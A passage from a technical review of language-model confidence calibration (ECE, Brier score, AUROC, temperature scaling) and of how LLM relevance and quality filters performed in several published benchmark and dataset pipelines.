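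The share of yeses across repeated runs measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, ran Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, ten times on each of 2,000 trivia questions. It was right every time on 48% of them, wrong every time on 36%, and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 15%. These were open questions, so the ten wrong answers need not have been identical. A yes-or-no filter has only one possible wrong answer, so ten wrong runs would produce a share of exactly 0 or 1, the most confident score possible.

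### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from the frequency of being right. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

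The Brier score works on single verdicts. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Take ten invented verdicts, five at a confidence of 0.9 and five at 0.7.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
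|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.25 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 1.30/10 = 0.13.

Now suppose the model had given all ten verdicts a confidence of 0.8. Eight of the ten are right, so the confidence matches the accuracy and the ECE falls to 0, its best possible value. But the team could no longer use the scores to find the two mistakes, which were both among the five verdicts originally scored 0.7. The Brier score reflects part of this loss, as it worsens from 0.13 to 0.16.

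The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The original scores have an AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81, and the constant score has 0.5, which is chance level. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a simulation of 100,000 questions, where a score of 0.5 for every question had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

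A team with labelled examples can correct poor calibration afterwards. In the table, it would replace 0.9 with 1.0 and 0.7 with 0.6, which would bring the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.12. The AUROC would stay at 0.81 because the order of the scores wouldn't change. Replacing scores this way can't fix poor discrimination, because two verdicts that had the same score would still have the same score afterwards.

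### How well recent models rate their own answers

Most tests of confidence use questions with known answers. For ConfidenceBench, the lead author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions without help from a language model and kept them private so that they could not be in any model's training data. Fifty questions test spatial reasoning, fifty test exact arithmetic, and fifty test recall of particular words in well-known books. The other fifty ask for facts that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times.

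Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. But this baseline is harder for some models to beat than others, because a model that always reported its own accuracy a as its confidence would score a(1 − a), which is highest when the model is right half the time. The last column of the table gives this fairer baseline for each model, calculated from the published accuracies.

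| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant confidence at own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
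| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Twelve of the fifteen models gave confidence scores that did better than one fixed score per model would have, so their scores were informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores did no better than its fixed score, and Claude Sonnet 4's did slightly worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better if it had given a score of 55 every time. It was among the newest models tested, so a small, cheap, recent model may be a risky choice for a large filtering job.

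The good results probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the four kinds of question differ so much in difficulty. A human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105 and was right on 88% of the arithmetic questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. A forecaster who knew only the volunteer's accuracy in each category would have scored 0.157, against 0.208 for a constant forecast, so recognising the type of question could account for about half of the volunteer's advantage. The items in a filter's pool are more alike, so recognising their type would improve the score less.

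*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. Confidence still rose strongly with accuracy, which is the best general evidence that stated confidence scores are useful.

The error depended on how hard the questions were. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. In one task, models estimated a person's age at death and the probability that the estimate was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. People make the same mistake,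 and the usual explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. If the same pattern holds for relevance verdicts, a cybersecurity filter will be overconfident on hard cases, such as questions about networks and programming, and underconfident on easy ones, such as questions about medieval history.

The study also gave the models a task that resembles filtering. They read 2,000 ready-made question-and-answer pairs, half with false answers, and stated their confidence that each answer was correct. They tended to be overconfident here too.

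### Scores that hardly vary

Small models often give nearly the same confidence score every time. When Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B for an answer and a percentage on 1,000 trivia questions, 97.7% of its confidence scores were at the ceiling, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. The AUROC was 0.554, barely above chance. Newer small models behave similarly when they reason first. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the scores for wrong answers also clustered at the top.

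Training can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy without making its scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised squared error, a form of the Brier score. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model only moved between a few high values it used often. Its success rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

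Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma to state a confidence that reflected how often it had been right over ten runs. The preregistered version made the scores worse, because the training examples included almost no low confidences. A second version, which he labels exploratory, raised the AUROC to 0.774. It gave 95% confidence on about half the questions, of which it got 77.1% right, and 5% on the other half, of which it got 22.3% right. These scores separate right answers from wrong ones well, but nearly one in four answers marked 95% was wrong, rather than the one in twenty that the score implies.

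### Better signals inside the model

Despite the poor numbers, the model contains better information about whether its answers are right. On the same trivia questions, the spread of probabilities over the first token of Gemma's answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.701. A simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.805.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fitted one linear classifier to predict from the activations how often the model would be right, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked reasonably well, but they relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the model's internal space. Two random directions in a space that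 large are also nearly perpendicular, so the result means that the signals are unrelated, not that they conflict. When they adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence followed the accuracy signal, the ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11.

They also found that when the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, the activations associated with high confidence partly matched those associated with being right. When it rated its chances and solved the problem in the same reply, the two sets of activations pointed in opposing directions. A team might therefore get a more reliable confidence score by asking for it in a separate request, though none of these studies tested that on relevance verdicts.

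Some teams can read token probabilities, though few can read activations. Xia and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability a model gives the word "True" when it judges its own answer, a measure of the same kind as the yes-token probability. The table gives averages over 11 models, mostly from 2024, on science questions (SciQ) and questions about more obscure facts (PopQA).

| | SciQ, stated | SciQ, "True" probability | PopQA, stated | PopQA, "True" probability |
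|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The token probability sorted better on both sets, but both measures were badly miscalibrated on the harder one. An ECE of 0.61 means confidence differed from accuracy by 61 percentage points on average.

Token probabilities can be corrected, however. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. They used another 1,000 questions to correct its probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The best constant was 4.1, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. In a choice between two words, dividing by 4.1 turns a probability of 0.99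 into 0.75 and one of 0.9999 into 0.90. After the correction, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. GPT-4o's stated confidence, on a ten-step verbal scale, separated right from wrong answers less well.

### Rewording the request

Evidence is mixed on whether the wording of the prompt changes the score. Xia and colleagues tried ten versions of the instruction to answer the question, such as "provide an answer to the question" in place of "answer the question". Stated confidence hardly changed, with a standard deviation across the versions that averaged 0.01 on SciQ and 0.02 on PopQA. But they varied only the request for an answer, not the request for a confidence score. Scores that are always near the maximum will also look steady under any wording. The same scores barely changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning, which is a reason to think they are steady because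 they are insensitive.

The wording of a confidence instruction can change whether a model follows it. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage sure and otherwise to pass, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect on it. They then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma pass on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%, as it should. A filter prompt that says "answer yes only if you are at least 80% sure" may therefore work with one model and have no effect on another. A team can check this by changing the percentage and counting how many items get a yes.

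### Confidence in relevance verdicts

Far fewer studies test confidence scores on relevance judgments. In the study by Yu and colleagues described earlier, the small open models were about as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models graded passages from three search collections on the 0-to-3 scale. In a separate request, each model saw its own grade and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 100. A grade counted as right only if it matched the human grade exactly. The larger models tended to be highly confident even when wrong, while Llama-3-8B gave lower confidence scores whether it was right or wrong.

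The researchers then told the models to take on a personality. When told to be casual and disorganised, the models were less confident in their wrong grades than with no personality, in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and collection. The combined score that Chen and colleagues use also improved every time. That score is the harmonic mean of the average confidence in right verdicts and 1 minus the average confidence in wrong ones.

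Lower confidence scores alone can raise this metric. A model that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.9 gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and one that gives every verdict 0.5 gets 0.50, though neither model's confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. So the improvement shows that a sentence about personality, unrelated to the passage, shifts the confidence score, but not that the casual models' scores were any better at this.

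Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the scores contain useful information. On a fourth collection, they trained a classifier to predict the human grade from the grades and confidences that one model gave under all eleven conditions (ten personalities and none). They used a tenth of the collection's 4,304 pairs for training and the rest for testing. Including the confidences raised kappa for each of the three models, with and without step-by-step instructions. The gain ranged from 0.008 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.043 for Llama-3-8B, so the confidences added a little information, and extracting it took about 430 human labels.

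The study closest to a domain filter is older. In *DIRAS*, Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024) asked models whether passages from companies' climate reports would help answer a given question, and included a definition of relevance in the prompt. The test had 11 questions with 60 passages each. Two people labelled every question-passage pair, and an expert settled their disagreements. The team also marked pairs as doubtful if the annotators had disagreed or had agreed that the passage was only partly relevant.

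The study compared stated confidence with the probability of the "Yes" or "No" token for GPT-4 and for a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts. All figures are out of 100, and higher is better.

| | Calibration | Ranking of passages | Finding doubtful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated confidence | 94.4 | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4, token probability | 93.3 | 80.9 | 28.8 |
| Tuned Llama 3 8B, stated confidence | 94.0 | 86.0 | 40.2 |
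| Tuned Llama 3 8B, token probability | 94.4 | 89.2 | 41.6 |

GPT-4's stated confidence was clearly better than its token probability at identifying the passages that people found hard to judge. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for asking a filter model to state its confidence. For the tuned Llama, token probability was slightly better on every measure.

Reasoning may explain the difference. GPT-4 wrote a reason before its verdict, and that reason had probably already determined the verdict, so the probability of the verdict token was a poor measure of the model's doubt. When Ni and colleagues trained Llama to write a reason first, the calibration figure for its token probability fell from 94.4 to 90.8. The figure also fell for the other two small models they tuned.

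The calibration column averages the AUROC with the two calibration measures, so a reader can't tell which of them was good. Embedding models, which compare texts numerically and return no verdict, scored about 84 on it, so 94 is less impressive than it looks. The prompt's wording mattered in this test too. When the team asked GPT-4 for the probability that the passage was relevant, instead of a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, calibration barely changed, but the score for finding doubtful pairs fell from 54.0 to 44.7.

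### What a threshold does when scores bunch

If the relevance score is calibrated, a team can set the threshold by comparing the harm of admitting an irrelevant question with the harm of losing a relevant one. If the first does four times the harm of the second, the team should keep a question only when its probability p of being relevant satisfies p > 4(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 0.8. A stricter benchmark needs a higher threshold, which the team can set without running the model again.

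Bunched scores limit the choice of cutoff. The fine-tuned Gemma gave only scores of 5% or 95%, so every cutoff between them would produce the same two groups, and moving it could not trade a little recall for a little precision. Before fine-tuning, 97.7% of scores were at the ceiling, so a cutoff could accept nearly everything or nothing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence scores in ConfidenceBench fell almost entirely near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so a team could usefully adjust the cutoff only within the top fifth of the scale. The next section describes a published filter that gave nearly every item 10 out of 10.

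Ni and colleagues report that their tuned Llama kept a good F1 over a wide range of thresholds, and they recommend using a threshold instead of the usual practice of fetching a fixed number of passages per question. But bunched scores can make a model look robust in this way. If few scores lie in the middle of the scale, moving the threshold there changes few verdicts, whether or not they are right.

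The remedy for tightly clustered scores depends on where they come from. Token probabilities between 0.99 and 1 still differ from one another, and temperature scaling spreads them out without changing their order. Confidences the model states are round numbers, and if a thousand items all score 95, the scores can't be used to rank them. Averaging the stated confidence over several runs may break some ties, but it takes more compute.

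### Why a threshold doesn't travel between pools

Prevalence changes what a score means, just as it changes precision, so a threshold that works in one pool can fail in another. Suppose a team tunes its filter on a test set in which half the questions are about cybersecurity, and finds that 90% of the items scoring 0.9 are relevant. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds that an item is relevant by 9.

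In a real pool where 5% of questions are relevant, the same score gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. The table repeats this calculation for other scores. The calculation assumes that relevant items have the same score distribution in every pool, as do irrelevant items, and that only the proportion of relevant items changes.

| Score, calibrated where half the items are relevant | Share relevant at 5% prevalence | Share relevant at 1% prevalence |
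|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 50% |

To find items that are 90% likely to be relevant in the 5% pool, the team would need a score that multiplies the odds by 9 × 19 = 171, which is 0.994 on the test-set scale. A model that states its confidence in steps of five percentage points can't give that score, so bunching is a bigger problem when prevalence is low.

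Test sets often contain a higher share of relevant items than the pool, because a random sample would hold too few to learn from. Ni and colleagues drew half of their test passages from the top five search results for each question. They later used the tuned Llama on a larger collection, in which the original analysts had marked only 595 of about 43,000 pairs (1.4%) as relevant. The analysts had missed some, so the true share was higher, but probably still far below the test set's.

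The team relabelled 288 chosen pairs, particularly those that Llama called relevant but the analysts had not marked. The higher the model's confidence in such a pair, the more often the new labels agreed with its verdict. About 60% of these pairs had a confidence above 0.99, and almost all of those turned out to be relevant. The tuned model's token probability was therefore reliable at the very top of the scale, even though relevant items were rare in the pool. Agreement was lower at lower thresholds, so a cutoff of 0.5 carried over from the test set would have admitted more mistakes.

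Moving the filter to a new pool can also change the scores if that pool contains more near misses, which GPT-4.1-mini rejected less reliably in the comparison with human judges. The team therefore has to choose the threshold again, using labelled items from the new pool.

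## What published LLM filters let in and threw out

Teams that publish a filtered dataset seldom report their filter's sensitivity and specificity. Most report how many items went in, how many came out, and how often the filter agreed with people on a sample. Readers can often work out from those figures which kind of mistake the filter made. Sometimes the figures are inconsistent with each other.

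### High accuracy in a mostly irrelevant pool

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is a set of prompts for measuring which side language models take when people ask them to write about political issues. To find issues that people really raise, the team collected 1.77 million messages that users had sent to chatbots. Simple rules removed non-English text, coding questions and other obvious mismatches, which left about 408,000. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 then answered yes or no to whether each remaining message was related to politics, including any controversial or value-laden topic. It kept 32,134, or 7.9%.

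To test the filter, two people labelled 1,000 messages drawn at random from the 408,000. They called 75 clearly relevant and 80 borderline, depending on how openly the message dealt with a political issue. As with the hospital question, the team had to decide whether borderline messages count. Röttger and colleagues counted them as relevant to avoid narrowing the pool too early. On that definition, GPT-4 matched the labels on 94.7% of the sample (53 mistakes), compared with 84.5% (155 mistakes) for answering "no" every time.

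The team reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for relevant messages and the F1 for irrelevant ones) of 0.89 in one place and 0.90 in another. A value of about 0.895 would fit both, and it implies that about 34 of GPT-4's 53 mistakes were relevant messages it missed, out of 155, and about 19 were irrelevant messages it accepted. Its sensitivity on the sample would then be 78% and its specificity 98%. Both are probably slightly too high, because the team tried five prompts with two models and picked the best combination on the same 1,000 labels. GPT-4's macro F1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 across the five prompts.

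GPT-4's results on the full pool do not match its results on the sample. With 34 misses and 19 false positives, it would have marked 140 of the 1,000 sampled messages as relevant, or 14%. Even if all 53 mistakes had been misses, it would have marked 102, or 10.2%. Yet it kept only 7.9% of the full pool, and a random sample of 1,000 would rarely differ from the pool by that much. GPT-4 may have classified messages differently in the full run, the sample may have held a larger share of political messages than the pool, or the team may have counted duplicates differently at the two stages. If the sample was representative, about 63,000 messages in the pool were relevant, and the filter removed roughly half of them even if everything it kept was relevant.

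These losses could change which issues the benchmark covers. The team grouped the kept messages by meaning, ignored groups of fewer than 15, and drew 212 issues from the groups by hand. An issue with 25 relevant messages in the pool would disappear if the filter missed half of them. The manual review caught messages the filter had wrongly kept, removing 94 groups of spam and 44 groups that shared only a format, such as requests to correct grammar. It could not bring back an issue that had never formed a group.

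The next step shows a similar contrast. GPT-4o picked out the messages that asked for help with writing, keeping about 8,700, and had a macro F1 of 0.93 on 500 labelled messages. Four graduate students then read the 8,700 and turned 5,362 of them into reusable templates. They set aside the rest because the messages named no specific issue, did not ask for writing help or were unsuitable for some other reason. People therefore read everything the filter kept, while the only check on the 23,000 messages it rejected was the labelled sample.

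The pass rate also varied by source. GPT-4's politics filter kept 41% of the messages from PRISM, a collection designed to capture differing preferences about how models should behave, and 6% of those from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. The filter's precision probably differed between the two, because precision depends on how common political messages are in each source. PRISM supplied under 2% of the pool, so a random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about 18 from PRISM, too few to measure the filter's accuracy there.

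### Filters that run behind a keyword search

Scanning a large pool for keywords takes less compute than showing every item to a model, so some teams do that first and give the model only the matches. Roytburg and Miller (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to study how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 216 terms, and 11,831 matched.

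Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the titles and abstracts in batches of eight, each batch from a single conference. For each paper it returned a yes or no, a category, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason. Its instructions were to accept papers whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, both defined in the prompt, and to reject papers with only a loose connection. For safety, the prompt's example of a paper to reject was one on protecting a system from ordinary cybersecurity threats. Gemini kept 6,442 papers, just over half.

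The share it kept varied widely between conferences. The table shows the five largest sources.

| Source | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by Gemini | Share of matches kept | Share of all papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% | 4.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% | 6.7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% | 5.5% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% | 5.1% |
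| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% | 5.7% |

At three smaller conferences on ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI, Gemini kept at least 95% of the keyword matches, as expected. The gap between the shares it kept at NeurIPS and ICLR is harder to explain, since both are general machine-learning conferences that publish similar work. The keywords matched 12.8% of NeurIPS papers but only 5.8% of ICLR papers, and after Gemini's filtering the shares of papers left were close. Gemini may have removed a surplus of loose matches at NeurIPS. If so, the 98% it kept at ICLR is not a sign of a lax filter, but the keywords may have missed relevant ICLR papers.

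An LLM filter can't recover papers that the keyword search before it missed. In Roytburg and Miller's test, the keywords missed 7 of 75 known safety papers and 15 of 75 known ethics papers. The real losses are probably larger, because the known papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The final set contains nearly equal numbers of papers with only safety keywords (2,874) and only ethics keywords (2,959), but correcting both counts for the miss rates in the test would put ethics about 17% ahead.

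Two annotators checked 120 of Gemini's decisions, 40 each from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. One agreed with Gemini on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but that is just their raw agreement rate, 111 out of 120. If the sample had the same pass rates as the conferences overall, Gemini kept about 71 of the 120 papers, and kappa would be about 0.84, which is still high.

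The results aren't broken down by kept and rejected papers. Gemini disagreed seven times with the annotator whose labels were closer to its own. If all seven disagreements were over rejected papers, about one rejection in seven would have been wrong, or about 770 across the whole run. If all seven were over kept papers, about 640 papers in the final set wouldn't belong there. The sample also included no ICLR papers. Gemini made only one mistake on the 225 examples the team had collected to test the keywords, but those were clear cases, either papers from the surveys or unrelated ones.

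Even a modest number of wrong rejections could affect the study's main finding, that 83% of co-authorship links join authors from the same field, because the links between fields depend heavily on a small group of papers and authors. A filter that asks for a paper's main topic might reject papers that touch on both subjects without centring on either. If Gemini rejected such papers more often than others, the two fields would look further apart than they are. Agreement on 120 decisions is too coarse a check to rule this out.

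*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of how well LLM benchmarks measure what they claim to, also used an LLM to filter research papers. A keyword search first reduced 46,114 conference papers to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, then applied three criteria and passed 522. Experts read all 522, also applied a fourth criterion (whether the benchmark was new), and kept 445.

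The experts' reading removed nearly all the damage from wrong acceptances, but it could not recover eligible papers among the 1,667 that GPT-4o mini rejected. The model had an F1 of 84% on 50 labelled papers. At least 85% of the papers it passed met its three criteria, since the experts accepted 445 of the 522 using those criteria and a fourth. These figures imply a sensitivity between about 72% and 83%, so the review would have missed roughly 90 to 170 eligible papers. This estimate is very rough, because a random sample of 50 would contain only about a dozen eligible papers. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the step may have introduced systematic false negatives, and add that they used the model only to exclude papers. Nobody reviewed those exclusions afterwards.

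### Valid items among the rejects

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) gives the clearest view of what a filter rejected, though its filter checks quality rather than subject. The paper describes a method for building tests of document search in finance, law and patents. GPT-5 Nano splits documents into single facts and rejects those that are incomplete, trivial or only about the document itself. GPT-5 then writes questions from the remaining facts, and GPT-5 Nano rejects any question that fails any of five checks, for example because it gives away part of its answer.

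Eight researchers used the same criteria as the model to audit 240 facts and 240 questions, half of which the filter had passed and half of which it had rejected.

| | Facts passed | Facts rejected | Questions passed | Questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: valid | 112 | 51 | 108 | 59 |
| Humans: flawed | 8 | 69 | 12 | 61 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The filter was wrong about 43% of the facts and 49% of the questions it rejected, but about only 7% of the facts and 10% of the questions it passed.

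Cho and Lee accept this trade because they would rather lose valid content than keep flawed questions that would undermine the benchmark. They treat "fail" as the positive class, so their recall of 89.6% for facts is the share of flawed facts that the filter caught, not the share of good facts that survived. They report that false negatives (flawed items that passed) made up only 4.2% of the 480 audited items, but only 240 of those items had passed the filter, and 8.3% of those 240 were flawed.

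The audit sampled equal numbers of passed and rejected facts, but the filter passed about 57% of all facts in the three domains. After adjustment for this difference, the filter passed about 74% of valid facts (its sensitivity). By this estimate, it would have rejected nearly 20,000 valid facts out of roughly 107,000 facts in total.

The team could tolerate this loss because it used only the three highest-ranked facts from each passage and could generate more questions for 22 to 35 US cents per question that reached the benchmark. A team that filters a fixed pool such as MMLU-Pro cannot replace the questions it loses.

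Even with plenty of questions to spare, the filter biases the benchmark if the valid questions it rejects are harder than the ones it keeps. Difficulty varies greatly in this benchmark. One of the stronger search models found all the evidence for 90.1% of the finance questions that needed one fact, but for only 8.5% of those that needed four. The auditors sampled all four depths equally, but the published counts combine them, so the false-rejection rate at each depth is unknown. Cho and Lee report scores separately for each depth, which avoids part of this problem, but the filter could still reject the harder questions within a depth.

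### Judges that approve almost everything

Other filters fail by rejecting hardly anything. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a project that tests models' knowledge of Taiwan. For part of the benchmark, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote questions about everyday life from community-edited articles. In an early version, three model judges all had to approve each question.

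Two of the judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions, and the third approved 36%. The two lenient judges together could have blocked at most 9% of the questions, so the panel must have passed between 27% and 36%, and the strict judge decided almost every case.

Approval rates alone can't show which judge was right. If most of the questions were sound, the strict judge was discarding good ones. The team gave ten candidate judges questions with deliberate defects, such as a wrong answer key, a fact missing from the source or malformed options. The competent candidates all caught every defect and disagreed only on subjective matters such as whether a question was interesting. The team replaced the panel with a judge that had passed this test and asked it only whether the source supported the marked answer and whether any other option was also correct. This judge rejected 256 of 2,939 questions.

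Planted defects need no human labels, because the team knows which items it spoiled. They show whether a judge catches obvious faults, but not how many good questions it rejects, and the natural mistakes of a question-writing model may be subtler than planted ones. The equivalent test for a relevance filter would be to mix some obviously irrelevant questions into the pool. That would expose a filter that approves everything, but not one that accepts questions that are close to relevant but not quite.

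Graded scores can hide the same lack of selectivity. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested whether AI products search the web when they should. Half of its 400 questions asked about facts in news articles from November 2025. GPT-5 mini scored each of these from 0 to 10 for relevance to the fact it came from, and a question needed at least 8 to be kept. Of the 200 in the final set, 190 scored 10, nine scored 9 and one scored 8.

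Raising the cutoff from 8 to 9 would have removed one question, and raising it to 10 would have removed ten. The high scores are unsurprising because another model had written each question directly from the fact. Pathirage and Srijomkwan call the filter "nearly saturated" and do not treat it as evidence of quality beyond basic relevance. The scores of the kept questions don't show how many others scored below 8, but the small number at 8 and 9 suggests there was no large group just under the cutoff.

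In *SciToT*, Fris, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of vague requests for half-remembered scientific papers. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, wrote each request from clues about one paper, and Gemma 4 12B then scored the match between request and paper from 0 to 2. The team dropped only requests that scored 0. That removed two of 11,501, and people confirmed that both were bad. Of the rest, 369 scored 1 and 11,130 scored 2.

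Two annotators also graded 100 of the requests. Neither gave any a 0, and on average they gave 92.5% of them a 2. This supports the view that there was little to remove, although finding no bad requests in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or some 345 requests. Kappa was only 0.21 between the annotators, and 0.42 and 0.30 between Gemma and each of them. Kappa is a poor guide here because nearly every request got the same grade. Fris and colleagues conclude that the modest agreement limits what anyone can say about the filter's reliability.

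### A filter keeps what its question asks for

A filter can also apply its criterion correctly and still keep the wrong items if the criterion doesn't match what the team wants. To avoid questions that were too easy, an earlier design for OpenTWBench kept those a model could not answer without the source article. The surviving questions were about details such as registration fees and edition numbers, which a well-informed person in Taiwan would have no reason to know. The team discarded the design because it selected for memory of the articles rather than knowledge of Taiwan.

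Prompting the model to write questions that did not depend on the articles did not help either. The share that met this requirement fell from 40% to 32%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a team gets the quality it wants by filtering questions rather than by asking for better ones.

The web-search study shows a milder mismatch. Its news questions were meant to ask for facts a model could not know without searching, but the relevance score measured only whether a question matched its source fact. Without search, GPT-5 mini answered 101 of these questions instead of abstaining and got 72% of them right, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the answers were probably easy to infer from the wording or from general knowledge, and such questions could still score 10 for relevance.

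OpenTWBench used a different kind of filter to control difficulty. The team ran seven models on the 2,665 questions left after removing bad ones, and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. Such a filter tends to lower the scores of the models used for filtering, which could make the benchmark unfair to them compared with newer models. To check this, the team left out one model at a time, selected questions using the other six, and scored the omitted model.

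| Model left out | Score on all 2,665 questions | Score on the selected questions | Average of the other models on the selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% |

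The four weaker models scored within three points of the others' average, which suggests that the selection was not much harder for the panel than for an outsider. Nemotron and Gemma 3 changed places, although Huang and colleagues state that the ranking stayed the same everywhere. The two models differ by 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. The check measures only difficulty, so it cannot show whether the questions are about the right subject.

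### Who checked the rejected items and who used the scores

The table compares how people checked each filter's rejects, and what the team did with any score the model returned.

| Pipeline | Check on rejected items | Score requested and its use |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 1,000 labelled items from the whole pool; results not split into kept and rejected | None |
| Roytburg and Miller | 120 decisions; results not split | Confidence from 0 to 1; no reported use |
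| Bean and colleagues | 50 labelled papers | None reported |
| Cho and Lee | 120 rejected facts and 120 rejected questions, reported separately | Scores from 0 to 1 when ranking the survivors; only their order used |
| Huang and colleagues | Planted defects | None |
| Pathirage and Srijomkwan | Models ran the validation steps | Relevance from 0 to 10; cutoff at 8 |
| Fris and colleagues | Both rejects confirmed by hand | Grade from 0 to 2; only 0 dropped |

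Only Cho and Lee checked a substantial sample of rejected items and reported the result separately. Nearly half of those items were valid. Their filter rejects any question that fails any of five checks, so the rate may be lower for a filter that judges only relevance. Most of the other teams put their human effort into the kept items, where mistakes are easier to find because people go on to work with them.

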